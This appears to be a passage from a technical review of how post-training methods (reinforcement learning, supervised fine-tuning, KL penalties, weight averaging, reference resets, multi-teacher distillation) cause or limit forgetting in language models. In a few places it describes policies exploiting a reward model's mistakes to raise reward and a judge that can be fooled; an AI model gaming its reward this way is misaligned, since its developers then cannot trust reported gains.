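*RL's Razor* also contains a theorem about why reinforcement learning should stay close to the original model. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, sampling from the original model and keeping only the right answers gives its distribution restricted to right answers. Of all distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest KL(trained ‖ original). The KL-penalized optimum also approaches this distribution as β approaches zero. *RL's Razor* models reinforcement learning as repeatedly keeping the right answers and then fitting the model to them as closely as possible, and proves that this process converges to the nearest always-correct policy the model can represent.

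The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the model belongs to an exponential family, a class of distributions with a convenient geometry. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't belong to one. The proof also requires the fit in each round to be exact, or the errors over all rounds to add up to a finite total. Ordinary training takes one small gradient step before sampling again, rather than fitting exactly in each round.

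Suppose a model gives one right answer a probability of 0.4 and another 0.2. It samples the first twice as often, so training reinforces the first twice as much and widens its lead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in its mathematical model, training without a KL penalty ends with all the probability on the right answers that were most likely at the start. In this example, that result would be 0.92 nats from the original model. The nearest solution, which keeps both answers in their original proportions, is 0.51 nats away, and always giving the less likely answer is 1.61 nats away. Training therefore favors nearby solutions in this example, but less strongly than the theorem implies.

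### How well does distance predict forgetting?

In the language models of *RL's Razor*, the same divergence explained less of the variation, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. Their 1-billion-parameter Llama shows how the relationship can fail:

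| Training of Llama 1B | KL(original ‖ trained) | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| MMLU, imitating its own earlier answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| MMLU, imitating the larger Llama | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO on Countdown moved the model further than either kind of imitation did on MMLU, yet the model forgot nothing. This comparison is loose because each divergence is measured on that task's own prompts, and a long response can accumulate more of it. But the two imitation runs on MMLU used the same task, and the run with the smaller divergence caused more forgetting.

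Other retests also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though it had only six runs for each model and task. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance in a small experiment. By that measure, a model trained by imitation and one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own text had moved equally far, but the imitation-trained model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other retained 95%.

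Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on to answer chemistry questions. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in the text. The model relied on 297 of them, about half of its total. After imitation, the set of heads it relied on included 52% of the original 297, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence.

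This suggests that a model can change what it writes while keeping much of the machinery that produces it. But the study does not directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' claim, which is about divergence on the new task, because it measured divergence on the old ones. Its reinforcement learning also started from the model that had already been trained by imitation. The comparison shows that further training brought some heads back into use, but it is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning would have preserved from the start. The heads were also identified using chemistry, the subject of the new training, so they may have little to do with the abilities at risk.

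### One hump or two

The link with KL divergence makes it puzzling that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which is mode-covering (it pushes the model to cover everything the target does), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which is mode-seeking (it lets the model concentrate on part of the target). One would therefore expect reinforcement learning to forget more.

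Chen and colleagues studied this with distributions over a single number. The target had a large hump near −3, representing old abilities, and a smaller one near 3.5, representing the new task. Their first model had a single hump, which started on the old one. To cover 90% of the new hump, it had to give up most of its overlap with the old one, losing 0.64 of it under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective. The supervised objective therefore forgot slightly less, as the usual intuition predicts.

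They then gave the model two humps of its own, one already near the old target and one at 0.5. Under the reinforcement learning objective, the second hump moved to 3.5 and the first barely moved. Under the supervised objective, the overlap with the old hump fell by 0.12. The supervised examples all came from the new hump, so the model could fit them better by taking probability away from the old one. With a lower learning rate, the supervised model did not forget, but it did not reach the new hump either.

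The protection weakens when the model starts too far from its target. In the main simulation, the model's second hump started 3 units from its destination. When Chen and colleagues increased this distance to between 4 and 6 units, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. A language model that has almost no chance of producing a good response may be in a similar position.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes explicit an important assumption in this kind of argument, that the reinforcement learning target includes the old behavior. It proves that reinforcement learning then keeps some weight on that behavior, while supervised training on new data alone ends with none. If a tenth of the supervised data were old, the supervised optimum would keep a tenth of its weight on the old behavior. Some of the contrast therefore comes from what the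 two targets contain rather than from the order of the KL divergence.

Treating the model as a single distribution also leaves out how an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation of why shifting the model's output distribution on the new task disrupts performance on old ones.

### Fresh samples or negative examples?

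GRPO differs from imitation in two ways at once. It trains on fresh samples from the current model, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Fresh samples from the current model | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Right answers only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Supervised fine-tuning |

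SimPO, a relative of DPO, compares right and wrong responses without a reference model. At the same accuracy, the two methods with fresh samples retained more and stayed closer to the original model. SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so adding wrong answers to fixed data did not prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results, in the table above, also suggest that fresh samples matter more than wrong answers. Their REINFORCE used no baseline, so a wrong answer earned zero and had no effect on the update, yet it forgot far less than imitation in every case. On Countdown, however, it learned much less than GRPO, so its good retention there is weaker evidence.

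Shenfeld and colleagues present this as a refutation of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as attributing the reduced forgetting to negative examples. The June 2026 version of that paper argues instead that GRPO doesn't change the weights on a prompt whose responses all score the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes them on every example. GRPO therefore makes no updates on prompts the model has mastered or on prompts that are beyond it.

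Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text on seven tasks, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each task by an average of 10.4 points with imitation and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, imitation lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%. Each result comes from a single run.

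The REINFORCE results count against half of the selective-update explanation, because REINFORCE without a baseline keeps updating on prompts that the model always gets right. The other half concerns prompts that are too hard. Chen and colleagues tested a version of imitation in which the original model wrote five responses to each prompt and then trained on the correct ones. This also skips every prompt the model cannot solve, but it still caused severe forgetting. When Lai and colleagues dropped such prompts before training, the average loss increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although on a pair of tasks this did better than dropping the same number at random. Selective updating may help, but the evidence for fresh samples is stronger.

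### What removing the KL penalty changed

The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, can't explain Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model result, because those runs didn't use one. Chen and colleagues trained with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), and found similar gains and losses in both cases, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

Lai and colleagues also removed the penalty. Average accuracy over the seven trained tasks barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable on the last three, and they had to restart it several times from an earlier checkpoint. The model also got worse at an old ability. Its score on a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when it reasoned before answering, whereas with the penalty the score had risen to 88.5%.

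### How fresh do the samples have to be?

Chen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points after training on the original model's own correct answers to MMLU. *RL's Razor* implies that such training should be ideal, since those answers come from the always-correct distribution nearest to the original model. A likely reason for the loss is that five samples are a tiny part of a distribution over whole responses. Over two passes through the data, the model assigns more and more probability to those particular wordings and moves away from the distribution that produced them. The digit task has only ten labels, so a sample can represent the distribution much better.

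Generating new samples at every step avoids this problem but takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues instead had two Qwen models generate new responses only at the start of each epoch, then trained each model on its own correct responses with the ordinary supervised loss. On IFEval and MMLU, this matched or beat the accuracy from imitating the larger Llama, with little or no forgetting. Supervised training on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

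In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate fixed solutions to mathematics problems for 5,000 steps. Its accuracy in mathematics rose by 14.3 points, but its score on a test of school science fell by 21.7. Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, mathematics rose by only 1.2 points while science fell by 4.3. To reduce this forgetting, they saved the model at ten points during a run and trained a new copy mostly on what those saved versions had written, without any reward. The new copy retained more of its earlier abilities than models trained by imitation, including one whose data was refreshed, but less than models trained by reinforcement learning.

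### Learning rate as a rival explanation

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that fresh samples reduce forgetting. Most comparisons change several factors at once, so this study varied them separately while a smaller model learned from a larger one. How much the smaller model forgot depended mainly on the learning rate, and much less on which of the two models wrote the training text. Fresh samples did help the smaller model solve harder versions of Countdown.

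Differences in learning rate are a serious problem for some of the evidence. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, and Cheng and colleagues used one 50 times higher. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is less affected because they tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate reduced forgetting under imitation, but the model then failed to match the target accuracy even after more epochs.

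It may also matter that the study's larger model supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A reasonable alternative such as "So" therefore still received some weight, whereas an example in ordinary imitation gives all the weight to one token.

Fresh samples are not strictly necessary either. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained on fixed data but moved the model toward its target through a series of nearby intermediate ones. The loss of earlier performance fell from over 53% to under 5%. Fresh samples are also not always enough. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that when a model trains on its own text with a teacher's guidance, a poorly matched teacher pulls it further from its starting point than the task requires. These results suggest that sampling from the current model is one good way to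 keep changes small and local, but not the only way.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Cheng and colleagues used larger models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, and got a less uniform result. They trained a Qwen and a Gemma model with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests their scores moved in opposite directions. Training Gemma to imitate a larger Qwen model lowered its scores on every test outside mathematics. The same imitation training lowered the smaller Qwen model's scores on only some of those tests, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored higher than the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

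Their explanation concerns strategies for solving problems. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time, systematic search 30% of the time and estimation 20%, and that algebra and search both work on all the training problems. In their theory, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies with the most support in training, in their original proportions. Imitation keeps only those the teacher demonstrated:

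| | Algebra | Search | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| After imitating a teacher that uses only algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If these habits carry over to a new question that requires search, reinforcement learning helps and imitation makes the model fail. If the question requires estimation, both make the model fail. Imitation can also do better than reinforcement learning when the teacher happens to demonstrate the strategy that the new question needs. This fits the better results for Qwen, whose teacher came from the same family.

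The theory is greatly simplified, since it assumes that the list of strategies is fixed and that the internal representations of different training problems don't overlap. In the real Qwen model, the average number of strategies found in the samples for each question did fall, from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 samples for the same question. Those strategies may have been either rare before training or new.

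The choice of algorithm also matters. Lai and colleagues tested reinforcement learning methods including ReMax, which samples a single response and compares it with the model's most probable one. Training with ReMax lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the model reasoned before answering, but raised it by 1.0 when the model did not. ReMax used both fresh samples and a KL penalty, so neither guarantees that a model keeps its earlier abilities.

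### From verifiable rewards to human preferences

None of these comparisons used a reward model fitted to human preferences. The argument about unlikely tokens should still apply with such a model, because it depends on who wrote the text and not on where the reward comes from. But other parts of the explanation depend on binary rewards for right or wrong answers.

With such a reward, many responses tie for the best score, and a method can choose the one nearest to the original model. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so the target is a single response unless there is a penalty for moving away from the original model. How far the model moves depends on when training stops and how strong the penalty is. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, and it ended up writing gibberish even though it learned only from its own samples.

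Selective updating also largely disappears when a reward model provides the scores. If it scores four responses of practically equal quality at 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A checker would have given all four the same score and caused no update. The finding that the KL penalty hardly matters is therefore a poor guide to preference training.

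The closest evidence from preference data concerns DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models, found that supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged general abilities even with a broad mixture of data, and that DPO was much more robust. Thede and colleagues also measured milder losses from DPO. But SimPO, which also learns from fixed comparisons, did no better than imitation in Shenfeld and colleagues' test. The difference may come from DPO's reference model, which SimPO lacks, but the studies also used different tasks and data.

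InstructGPT is a reason for caution because it trained on its own responses, with a learned reward and a KL penalty, and still lost a lot of ability. Some of that loss came from the supervised stage, however. To separate the effects of the two stages, one would have to train two copies of the same model, one to imitate preferred responses and the other by reinforcement learning on a reward model, and compare their earlier abilities once people like their responses equally well.

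## What keeps earlier abilities in place, and at what price?

OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's declines in reading comprehension and translation by adding ordinary text to the training. Other developers average the trained model's weights with the original's, update or drop the reference model, or train specialist models separately and then combine them. These methods protect different things, and most give up some of the preference gain.

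### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues alternated PPO updates with updates that raise the probability of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. They call the variant PPO-ptx. It maximizes

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average log π(z)

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets how much it counts. They used γ = 27.8 with β = 0.02. The new term holds the model's predictions on general text in place, whatever happens on the preference prompts.

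The earlier two-parameter model shows why this can work where a stronger KL penalty fails. Training on style alone raised θ to 3 and left φ, which affects only the other questions, at 0, so the model answered 27% of those questions correctly. If the pretraining text contains such questions with their answers, the new term adds a gradient of γ × (1 − 0.27) that raises φ, and this gradient shrinks as correct answers become likely again. The KL penalty on the style prompts can only lower θ, which undoes the style training, because it has no effect on φ.

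The results fit this account, because the mix worked better than even a hundredfold stronger KL penalty. The largest PPO-ptx model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. Labellers liked its responses about as much as those of the model trained without the mix. They preferred its responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

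Mixing in pretraining data takes extra computation. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. The method also requires access to the pretraining data, which developers who start from someone else's model often lack, and it protects only what that data contains. Yuan's model lost a routing skill that it had learned from a short round of supervised fine-tuning on invented labels, so training on web text would not have preserved it.

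### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging needs no old data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took the weights θ₀ from before preference training and θ₁ from after it, and used

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The developer gets the old model at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. At α = 0.25, a weight that training moved from 2.0 to 2.6 becomes 2.15.

Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data are public. They first tuned it to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round the model wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on the chosen responses. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

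Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalizing changes to the model's outputs. Every method reduced both forgetting and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others at most settings, and comparisons with a KL penalty under PPO gave similar results. Averaging also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times as large as the preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small.

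It is not obvious why averaging should work better than stopping training early. In the model with one parameter, averaging θ = 0 and θ = 3 equally gives θ = 1.5, a point that training had already passed through. With billions of parameters, training follows a curved path, so averaging its two endpoints produces models that training never reached. Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain the benefit. The old and new models may rely on different features of the input, each of which sometimes fails, and the averaged model can use both sets.

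If their explanation is right, averaging should help most in layers that old and new tasks use in similar ways. When they averaged only the lowest layers, which handle basic properties of words, both the reward and the old scores improved. This led them to Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which divides the network into a few blocks, each with its own α, and searches for the ratios that give the highest reward while holding the overall amount of averaging steady. This method improved the trade-off further on OpenLLaMA-3B, and the gains carried over to Mistral-7B. The search uses only the reward, so it doesn't require a list of abilities to protect.

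Later work uses merging mostly to combine specialists, which are copies of one model that developers have trained separately on different domains. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, choose each layer's weights so that it reproduces every specialist's output on the inputs that specialist normally receives. For two specialists with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the least-squares solution is

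W = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂)(C₁ + C₂)⁻¹

where C₁ and C₂ record how large the inputs are in each direction. With single numbers in place of matrices, weights of 2 and 4 and mean squared inputs of 3 and 1 give (6 + 4)/4 = 2.5, closer to the specialist that uses the connection more. The method needs a few hundred sampled answers and no training. The merged model was on average more accurate than either specialist, but the samples mattered. The researchers had to remove mathematics answers that had got stuck repeating themselves.

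Merging specialist models often isn't enough on its own to match their performance. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a merge of specialists in images and text closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists. The same paper cites a uniform merge of text specialists that closed less than half.

### A fixed reference, a moving one, or none

Developers who keep a KL penalty have to choose a reference model, and the penalty measures how far the trained model has moved from it. A fixed reference pulls the model toward its original behavior for the whole run, but it also limits how much the model can learn. In a method called reference resets, developers replaced the reference with the current policy from time to time so that the growing penalty wouldn't outweigh the reward.

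In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If training converges before each reset, each stage multiplies the current reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so i stages produce the same policy as one run with a coefficient of β/i. In the earlier example with three responses, one stage at β = 1 raises the probability of response C from 0.10 to 0.37, and a second stage raises it to 0.71, which is the optimum at β = 0.5.

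Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this is all that resets do. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in the role of the human judge. The table gives the percentage of summaries that this judge preferred to one written by a person:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
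| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped GRPO a lot in three of four cases, and for Pythia 1B no fixed β matched them. The benefit must therefore come partly from how training proceeds. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flatness. They argue that policies which exploit a reward model's mistakes are often at sharp maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters would greatly reduce its reward. During each stage, the gradient spiked and then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so a reset at that point starts the next stage with a more trustworthy reward.

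This requires many more training steps, and it doesn't always pay. On general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resets did about as well as a fixed reference:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

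Gradient regularization, which did best, directly penalizes the size of the gradient. It needs a second gradient calculation per step, which raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds in a setup where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

These experiments measured response quality on the trained task. None tested whether the models could still translate or do arithmetic. Resets probably protect such abilities less well than a fixed reference, because after the first reset the objective no longer refers to the original model. The blended reference of He and colleagues mixes the original model with the current policy, so the objective still depends partly on the original model.

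Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty altogether. Ackermann and colleagues list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among them, and note that the Kimi team kept it for stability. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a later model in the GLM series, gives the reason for removing it in a few words: "to accelerate RL improvement". Results on school mathematics help explain why the two camps disagree. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen 2.5 models solved after training with a rule that checks the answer, or with a small language model as judge:

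| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and brought no benefit when the check was reliable, but it prevented a collapse in the larger model when the judge could be fooled. Preference training resembles the second case, so most developers keep a penalty there. Wang and colleagues are an exception, since their method adjusts the reward instead. Both groups chose their approach mainly to suit the new task, so earlier abilities have to be protected some other way.

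### Several teachers, one student

GLM-5's developers restore earlier abilities in a final training stage. They first train the model on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, and each stage can erode abilities learned earlier. In the final stage, they use saved versions of the model from the earlier stages as teachers. The model writes a response to a prompt from one of those stages, and the version saved from that stage scores every token.

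Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD, applies the same procedure to specialists. Developers first give a base model broad supervised fine-tuning. They then make several copies and train each on one domain with whatever reward suits it. Finally, they freeze the specialists and train one more copy, the student, by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a prompt from a mixture of all the domains.
2. Have the student write a response.
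3. Send the response to the specialist for that domain, which reads it in one pass and returns the probability it would have given each token.
4. Raise the probability of tokens that the specialist finds more likely than the student does, and lower the others.

The advantage of each token is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the loss for a response of n tokens is

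−(1/n) Σₜ Aₜ log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with Aₜ treated as a fixed number when computing the gradient. For example:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the student | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the teacher | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Advantage | +1.10 | 0 | −2.30 |

This is the per-token KL penalty from ordinary preference training, with β = 1, the specialist replacing the reference model, and no other reward. On average, the update reduces KL(student ‖ teacher) at each token. The student trains on its own text, which the previous section linked to less forgetting, and each token gets its own signal rather than a share of one final score.

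Sampling one token at each position gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary, which means handling more than 100,000 numbers per token. A compromise is to use only the teacher's most likely tokens, but simply cutting off the KL sum there can reward the student for moving away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the sum includes only that token. A student that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.8) = 0, while a student that lowers the token to 0.29 gets a better score, 0.29 × ln(0.29/0.8) = −0.29. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, correct this by adding the teacher's probability to the loss and subtracting the student's. The second student's loss becomes −0.29 − 0.29 + 0.8, or about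 0.22, which is worse than the matching student's loss of 0.

### How it compares with other ways of combining skills

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then compared six ways of getting all three skills into one model. The last column puts the starting model at 0 and the specialists at 1 in each domain, then averages over domains:

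| Method | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist for that domain | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
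| Imitating the specialists' responses | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
| Plain average of weights | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
| Scaled sum of weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

Plain averaging of the three specialists did badly because it kept only a third of each one's changes to the starting weights. Adding those changes with a larger multiplier avoided most of this problem. When the model trained on one domain after another, its mathematics score fell while it learned software engineering. GLM-5's final stage is meant to reverse this kind of loss.

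MOPD's lead is modest. It solved eight more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than joint training did, but joint training scored higher on AIME 2025, 52.7% to 51.5%. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites a study of text specialists in which well-tuned imitation matched MOPD and merging recovered most of the gains. It also cites a video study in which MOPD beat averaging. So it is still unclear how much of MOPD's advantage comes from the method and how much from tuning.

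The teachers have to resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much stronger Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below its starting score. With the loss restricted to likely tokens, it fell to 0.4%. The divergence between student and teacher began at 0.19 nats per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. When a teacher assigns low probability to most of what the student writes, the student learns what to avoid but little about what to write instead. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to transfer only the change in the teacher's logits since its own starting point.

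Ma and colleagues also report that the student reached the specialists' level in instruction following after about 25,000 samples, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close. The 25,000 excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 sequences used to train each specialist. The practical advantage is that separate teams can work in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't require restarting the others.

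### What developers of large models have reported

Xiaomi used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full results, including for tasks where the best available teacher was the student's own starting version:

| Test | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
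| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | itself | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | itself | 86.2 |

The report states that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in all domains, but the table contradicts this. In web search, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. That teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so it may have been further from the student. In creative writing, the student's score fell by 3.9 points, a real loss of an earlier ability, even though its starting version was available as a teacher.

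For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA added MOPD to its usual sequence of reinforcement learning stages, with a warm-up followed by several rounds of distillation (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). For a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists each teacher's share of training: 30% for alignment, 20% for each of three visual skills, and 10% for a "self-anchor", presumably an earlier version of the student. DeepSeek used the method for V4 in place of a joint round of reinforcement learning, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which also lists similar distillation in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and the coding model KAT-Coder-V2. This wide use suggests that developers find the method practical, but it is weaker evidence of how much each model forgot. Measuring that requires scores from before and after, as in Xiaomi's table.

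The method can require a lot of memory. For Solar Open 2, Upstage trained twelve specialists, including ones for human preference, safety and declining to answer when appropriate. Each has 250 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter the set takes up about 6 terabytes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping all twelve in ordinary memory and moving one at a time onto the GPUs. Reading the responses is less demanding. Ma and colleagues ran their teachers on separate machines while the student was still generating text, which added almost no time.

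*Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a student can end up much further behind some teachers than others, even when every prompt goes to the right teacher. If the loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, domains with long answers dominate. With equal numbers of prompts, a domain whose answers average 10,000 tokens gets 95% of the weight when paired with one whose answers average 500. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as in the formula above, gives every response equal weight. Neither method directly protects an ability that no teacher covers and no prompt exercises.

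### Comparing two runs

A developer comparing how well methods preserve earlier abilities has to decide which abilities count before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to report only the tests on which scores held up. The list should include tasks that users rely on and the training does not target, with a maximum acceptable loss for each. Ma and colleagues' scale doesn't work for these tasks because it divides by the specialist's lead over the starting model, which is zero for an ability that nobody tried to improve.

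The comparison should also be at an equal gain in preference, since a method that leaves the model unchanged preserves every ability. This requires running each method at several strengths and plotting preference against retention. People or an independent judge should measure the gain, because a policy can raise the training reward by exploiting errors in that reward.

Here is an example with invented scores. The starting model scores 80 on reading and 70 on translation, and the developer will accept a loss of 5 points on each. Two methods, A and B, each run at a light and a strong setting. The win rate is against the starting model:

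| Run | Win rate | Reading | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 80 | 70 |
| A, light | 60% | 79 | 68 |
| A, strong | 70% | 75 | 60 |
| B, light | 60% | 78 | 69 |
| B, strong | 76% | 70 | 64 |

B's strong run scores 5 points lower than A's on reading, but it also gained more preference. At a 70% win rate, a straight line between B's two runs gives 73 on reading and about 66 on translation. A scores 75 and 60 at that win rate, so B is 2 points worse at reading and 6 points better at translation. Neither is acceptable there, because A has lost too much translation ability and B too much reading ability. On these curves, A stays within both limits up to a win rate of about 64%, and B up to 66%.

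The developer would then train each method at that setting with several random seeds. Suppose five runs of A that meet the limits have win rates of 64, 62, 66, 63 and 65%, and five runs of B have 69, 66, 63, 64 and 68%. The averages are still 64 and 66%, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so B's 2-point lead could easily be chance. More seeds might show which method is better. If they don't, the developer could reasonably choose whichever is cheaper to run.
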